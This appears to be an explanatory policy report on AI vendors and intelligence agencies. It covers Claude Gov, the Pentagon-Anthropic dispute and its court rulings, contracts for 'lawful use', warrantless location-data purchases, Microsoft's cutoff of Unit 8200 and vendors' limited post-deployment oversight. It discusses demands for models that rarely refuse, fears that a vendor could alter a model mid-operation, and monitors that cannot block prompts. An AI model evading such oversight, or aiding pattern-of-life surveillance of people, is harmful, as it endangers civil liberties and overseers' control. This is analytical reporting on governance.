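If the bill became law, BIS could apply its existing surveillance entries to hosted products. A vendor that let a foreign police force search stored voices over the internet could need a licence, much as if it had shipped the equipment. The bill would change less for a general model, because BIS would still need an entry or an "is informed" letter covering it.

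## When the customer is an intelligence agency

An intelligence agency can pass any identity check an access programme requires. Its analysts carry government identification, its networks are closely guarded, and gathering intelligence is its official job. In the United States, the agencies also vet the vendor. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. An agency and a vendor that trust each other's credentials can still disagree about what the agency may do with a model and who will check how it is used.

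### Claude Gov

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers who work on classified networks. The company said the models refused less often when given classified material, understood intelligence and defence documents better, and were more proficient in languages and dialects important to security work. The Defense Department had been using them through Anthropic's partners since March.

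Claude Gov gave one class of user more than everyone else had, whereas a capability gate withholds something from most users. There is good reason for this, since analysts who work only with documents marked secret can't use a model that hesitates over them because of that marking. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the agency's access.

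The extra languages matter more for surveillance because they improve document triage where public models are weakest. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's technology to analyse imagery and other intelligence data. The Pentagon also used Claude through Palantir, a data analytics company approved for classified operations.

The terms of use were also looser. By January 2026, they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The surveillance ban did not protect foreigners, so an analyst could use Claude Gov to work out the routine of a dissident in another country without breaking it.

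### The dispute over two prohibited uses

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department-wide AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts.

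Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. Anthropic also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

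Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying they were "very close here".

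Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that Anthropic had taken the dispute to the press and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the operation was probably the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

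### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. One ruled for it and the other against it.

| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law that Congress passed after a 2010 report | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
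| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. By then, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. It argued instead that the company might secretly change a future version before delivering it. Lin saw little sign that officials believed this. The Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation, and the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

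The Washington judges took that possibility more seriously. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" such a change. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the majority reasoned that the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever. Anthropic's motives didn't matter to the majority because the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

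Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate and deceptive subversion. She did not think Congress meant it to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms, and she warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same pressure.

The two rulings are compatible because the laws define the risk differently, and the Washington court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The second ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems. Two weeks before that ruling, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was already moving its classified work to other companies' models.

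On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

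### Who should set the limits

The government argues that elected authorities, not vendors, should decide how the military uses a tool. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a post by Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, who wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chooses Anthropic's directors.

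The argument is also practical, because armed forces cannot plan an operation around a supplier that might object halfway through. Michael said Anthropic told the Pentagon in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to this kind of uncertainty. Some critics of military AI share part of the concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, worries that private corporations can decide questions of warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility.

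Anthropic replies that it never claimed authority over military decisions. It declined to sell Claude for two uses and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose its vendor. A refusal to sell amounts to a veto only if nobody else sells an adequate product, and three rivals quickly agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. If all the leading companies imposed the same prohibitions, they would in effect be making national policy, and the government's argument would be much stronger.

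The two sides also disagree about how much the law already prevents. In February, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. If so, a contract term against it would restrict the department very little. The Pentagon could still reasonably object that it and Anthropic might define "mass surveillance" differently, and that the vendor's definition should not prevail. But the same ambiguity undermines Parnell's assurance, which depends on the government's definition.

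### The contracts for lawful use

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from seven companies on its classified networks. AP's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* (2026) lists Reflection as well as the six companies in its title. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* counts eight, including Oracle, and quotes the purpose as "lawful operational use". That phrase limits use only to what the law allows. If Congress or a court changes the law, the permitted uses change too, and the vendor has no separate say.

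The public knows a little about how such contracts work because the news site The Intercept sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The pages cover agreements worth up to $200 million each, which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, and later amendments to them.

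The Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions and give them test data. The companies agreed to refine their models for work that included intelligence analysis and to forecast the risks of their own products. Khlaaf calls this self-assessment a conflict of interest and would prefer independent assessments. The exchange gives vendors some idea of what the military wants their models for, but the briefings don't show what analysts later ask the models.

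OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which extended its models to classified networks, lets the company place its own engineers with military units. The government blacked out all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, which may have one.

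The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract that calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then retracted that statement. OpenAI says it rejected the wording and the final contract omits it, and the Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. The Pentagon had not released the correct version when the article appeared. The document at least shows that somebody at the Pentagon wanted the model to refuse less often, a change Anthropic had already made for classified material in Claude Gov.

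OpenAI says that its signed agreement forbids mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept argues that the deal ultimately allows any use the government considers legal. Outsiders cannot settle this while the relevant text is secret. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it discloses.)

### Location data without a warrant

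The biggest known gap in "lawful use" concerns data that agencies buy. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of location records. In June 2026, it extended this reasoning in *Chatrie v. United States* to much shorter periods, because even a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

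Both cases were about forcing a company to disclose records, and agencies maintain that neither applies when they buy data on the open market. An agency needs a warrant to get a week of someone's location data from their phone company, but the government's view is that it doesn't need one to buy a week of location data that a weather app recorded on the same phone.

Just Security cites press reports of several such purchases by the military:

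- US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency received location data from smartphones, including phones in the United States.
- Several branches of the military bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes people's browsing history.

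The Pentagon does not count these purchases as mass domestic surveillance. An analyst could therefore use a model to work out from purchased location records where thousands of Americans sleep and whom they meet, and still be within "lawful operational use" as the government reads it. The model would be most useful for linking the records to posts, names and opinions.

It would also let the analyst search for people by their opinions instead of starting with a particular person, for example by asking who in a dataset is likely to organise a protest against immigration raids. This search has the same base-rate problem as looking for one voice among a million. If 1,000 people in a dataset of a million are organisers, and the model correctly classifies 90 percent of organisers and 90 percent of everyone else, about 99 percent of the people it flags will not be organisers.

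The government can fairly argue that a ban would leave its analysts knowing less than their rivals, because advertisers and foreign intelligence services can buy the same records. But unlike an advertiser, the government can detain people or put them on a watchlist. The military's history gives particular cause for concern. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights and anti-war groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans.

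Current rules leave most decisions to the agencies. A 2024 policy framework for the intelligence agencies calls for extra protection of "sensitive" data that they buy. One test of sensitivity is whether the data reveals a "pattern of life" for more than a minimal number of Americans, but each agency applies the test itself and chooses its own safeguards. On 5 June 2026, the Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's rules for AI in national security with a memorandum that requires respect for civil liberties but does not specify how to ensure it. More detailed rules were due in September.

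In 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Senate never took it up. A similar proposal, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was pending in July 2026. Such a law would bind agencies whichever model they used. Anthropic's prohibition could bind only its own customers, and the Pentagon got around it by changing suppliers.

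### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft is the clearest example of a vendor that withdrew services from an intelligence agency over surveillance. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications much as the NSA does, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit was collecting millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank.

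Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened an investigation with an outside law firm but did not read what the unit had stored, because it regards that as the customer's private data. The investigators instead examined Microsoft's business records, including accounts, internal documents and emails. These showed that the Israeli defence ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, and this evidence supported parts of the Guardian's report.

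On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft continued to provide other services to Israel, including cybersecurity. The company enforced a use restriction by cutting off one unit's subscriptions because of what the unit was doing with them. It did not close the customer's whole account or control access to a single capability.

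The recordings survived because the unit had time to move them before Microsoft acted, about seven weeks after the first article. The Guardian reported that the archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes, enough for well over 100 million hours of phone-quality audio, and that the unit moved it out of the Netherlands within days of that article. The newspaper's sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

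The company also needed outside help to discover the problem. An earlier Microsoft review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft acknowledged then that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. It could see how much Azure storage the unit rented but could not tell from the amount what the files contained, whereas journalists had sources who knew.

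### The NSA's partial loss of Mythos 5

The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, kept using Anthropic's technology during the Pentagon dispute. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model, while department officials called the company a supply chain risk.

In June 2026, some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two anonymous sources. One said that the analysts found out on a Friday, apparently 19 June. The other said that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements.

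The first is the Commerce Department's June order against foreign users, which would have affected the NSA's American analysts only as a side effect. But Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone on 12 June, and the order alone doesn't explain why analysts heard about it a week later. They may have had separate access that lasted longer, or the message may have reached them late.

The second explanation comes from an unnamed US official, cited in a social media post by the Economist's defence editor. According to the official, the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, had been allowed to use Mythos only through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for security work. They lost access when that authority no longer applied. This second-hand account would explain why only parts of the agency lost the model.

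The title of DiMolfetta (2026), *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, suggests a third explanation. The dispute is a plausible background cause, since it made any new agreement with Anthropic harder to defend. But it doesn't explain the timing, because it had been going on since February without stopping the NSA from using Mythos Preview. The explanations can overlap. An agency that had relied on an early-access programme because it had no ordinary contract would have been badly placed when the order arrived.

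Whatever the cause, belonging to the same government that issued the order did not protect the NSA's access.

### What a vendor can check

How much a vendor can verify depends on where the model runs. On its own service, Anthropic could read enough of its users' requests to reconstruct the Chinese and Iranian operations in its threat reports. Microsoft, which rented out storage, saw how much data was stored but not what it contained. On a classified network, a vendor sees almost nothing. Judge Lin treated the following facts about Claude Gov as undisputed.

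| What the vendor can do | Commercial Claude | Unit 8200's storage on Azure | Claude Gov on a classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| See what the customer is doing | Yes, from requests and answers | Only from usage and business records | No |
| Block a request as it arrives | Yes | No, since it does not read the content | No, though the model may refuse |
| Switch the service off | Yes | Yes | No |
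| Enforce a rule about purpose | By monitoring and bans | By ending subscriptions, once somebody reports a breach | Only through the contract |

Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or its contractor, it cannot change the model, shut it down or see the prompts. To make changes, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 schoolchildren in Iran, he did not know.

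This weakens both sides' claims in the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic prohibited mass surveillance but had no means of checking that the Pentagon complied. The Pentagon could have broken the prohibition without the model stopping it, so Anthropic had much less control over operations than Hegseth's word "veto" implied. A contract can still deter misuse, because officials may not want to leave evidence of a breach for a court or a whistleblower to find. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) quotes a source who considers oversight after deployment a central part of the problem.

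The only technical gate that would still work on a classified network is one inside the model, such as refusal training or a missing module, because it travels with the weights. The Washington ruling makes such a gate legally risky. If a company trained its model to refuse pattern-of-life requests that the Pentagon considered lawful and necessary, the government could argue that the company had manipulated the product to deny its function. A company that disclosed the limit before signing would have a better defence, but the majority upheld Anthropic's exclusion even though Anthropic had been open about its two prohibitions.

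An inspector general or a judge with the right clearance could do the checking instead of the vendor, without giving a company access to secrets. Claude Gov already records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software that produces them cannot block anything. The reviewer could read the scores together with a sample of the prompts. The scoring software would need to change first, because software that looks for hacking or weapons could classify a request to sort purchased location records as routine office work.
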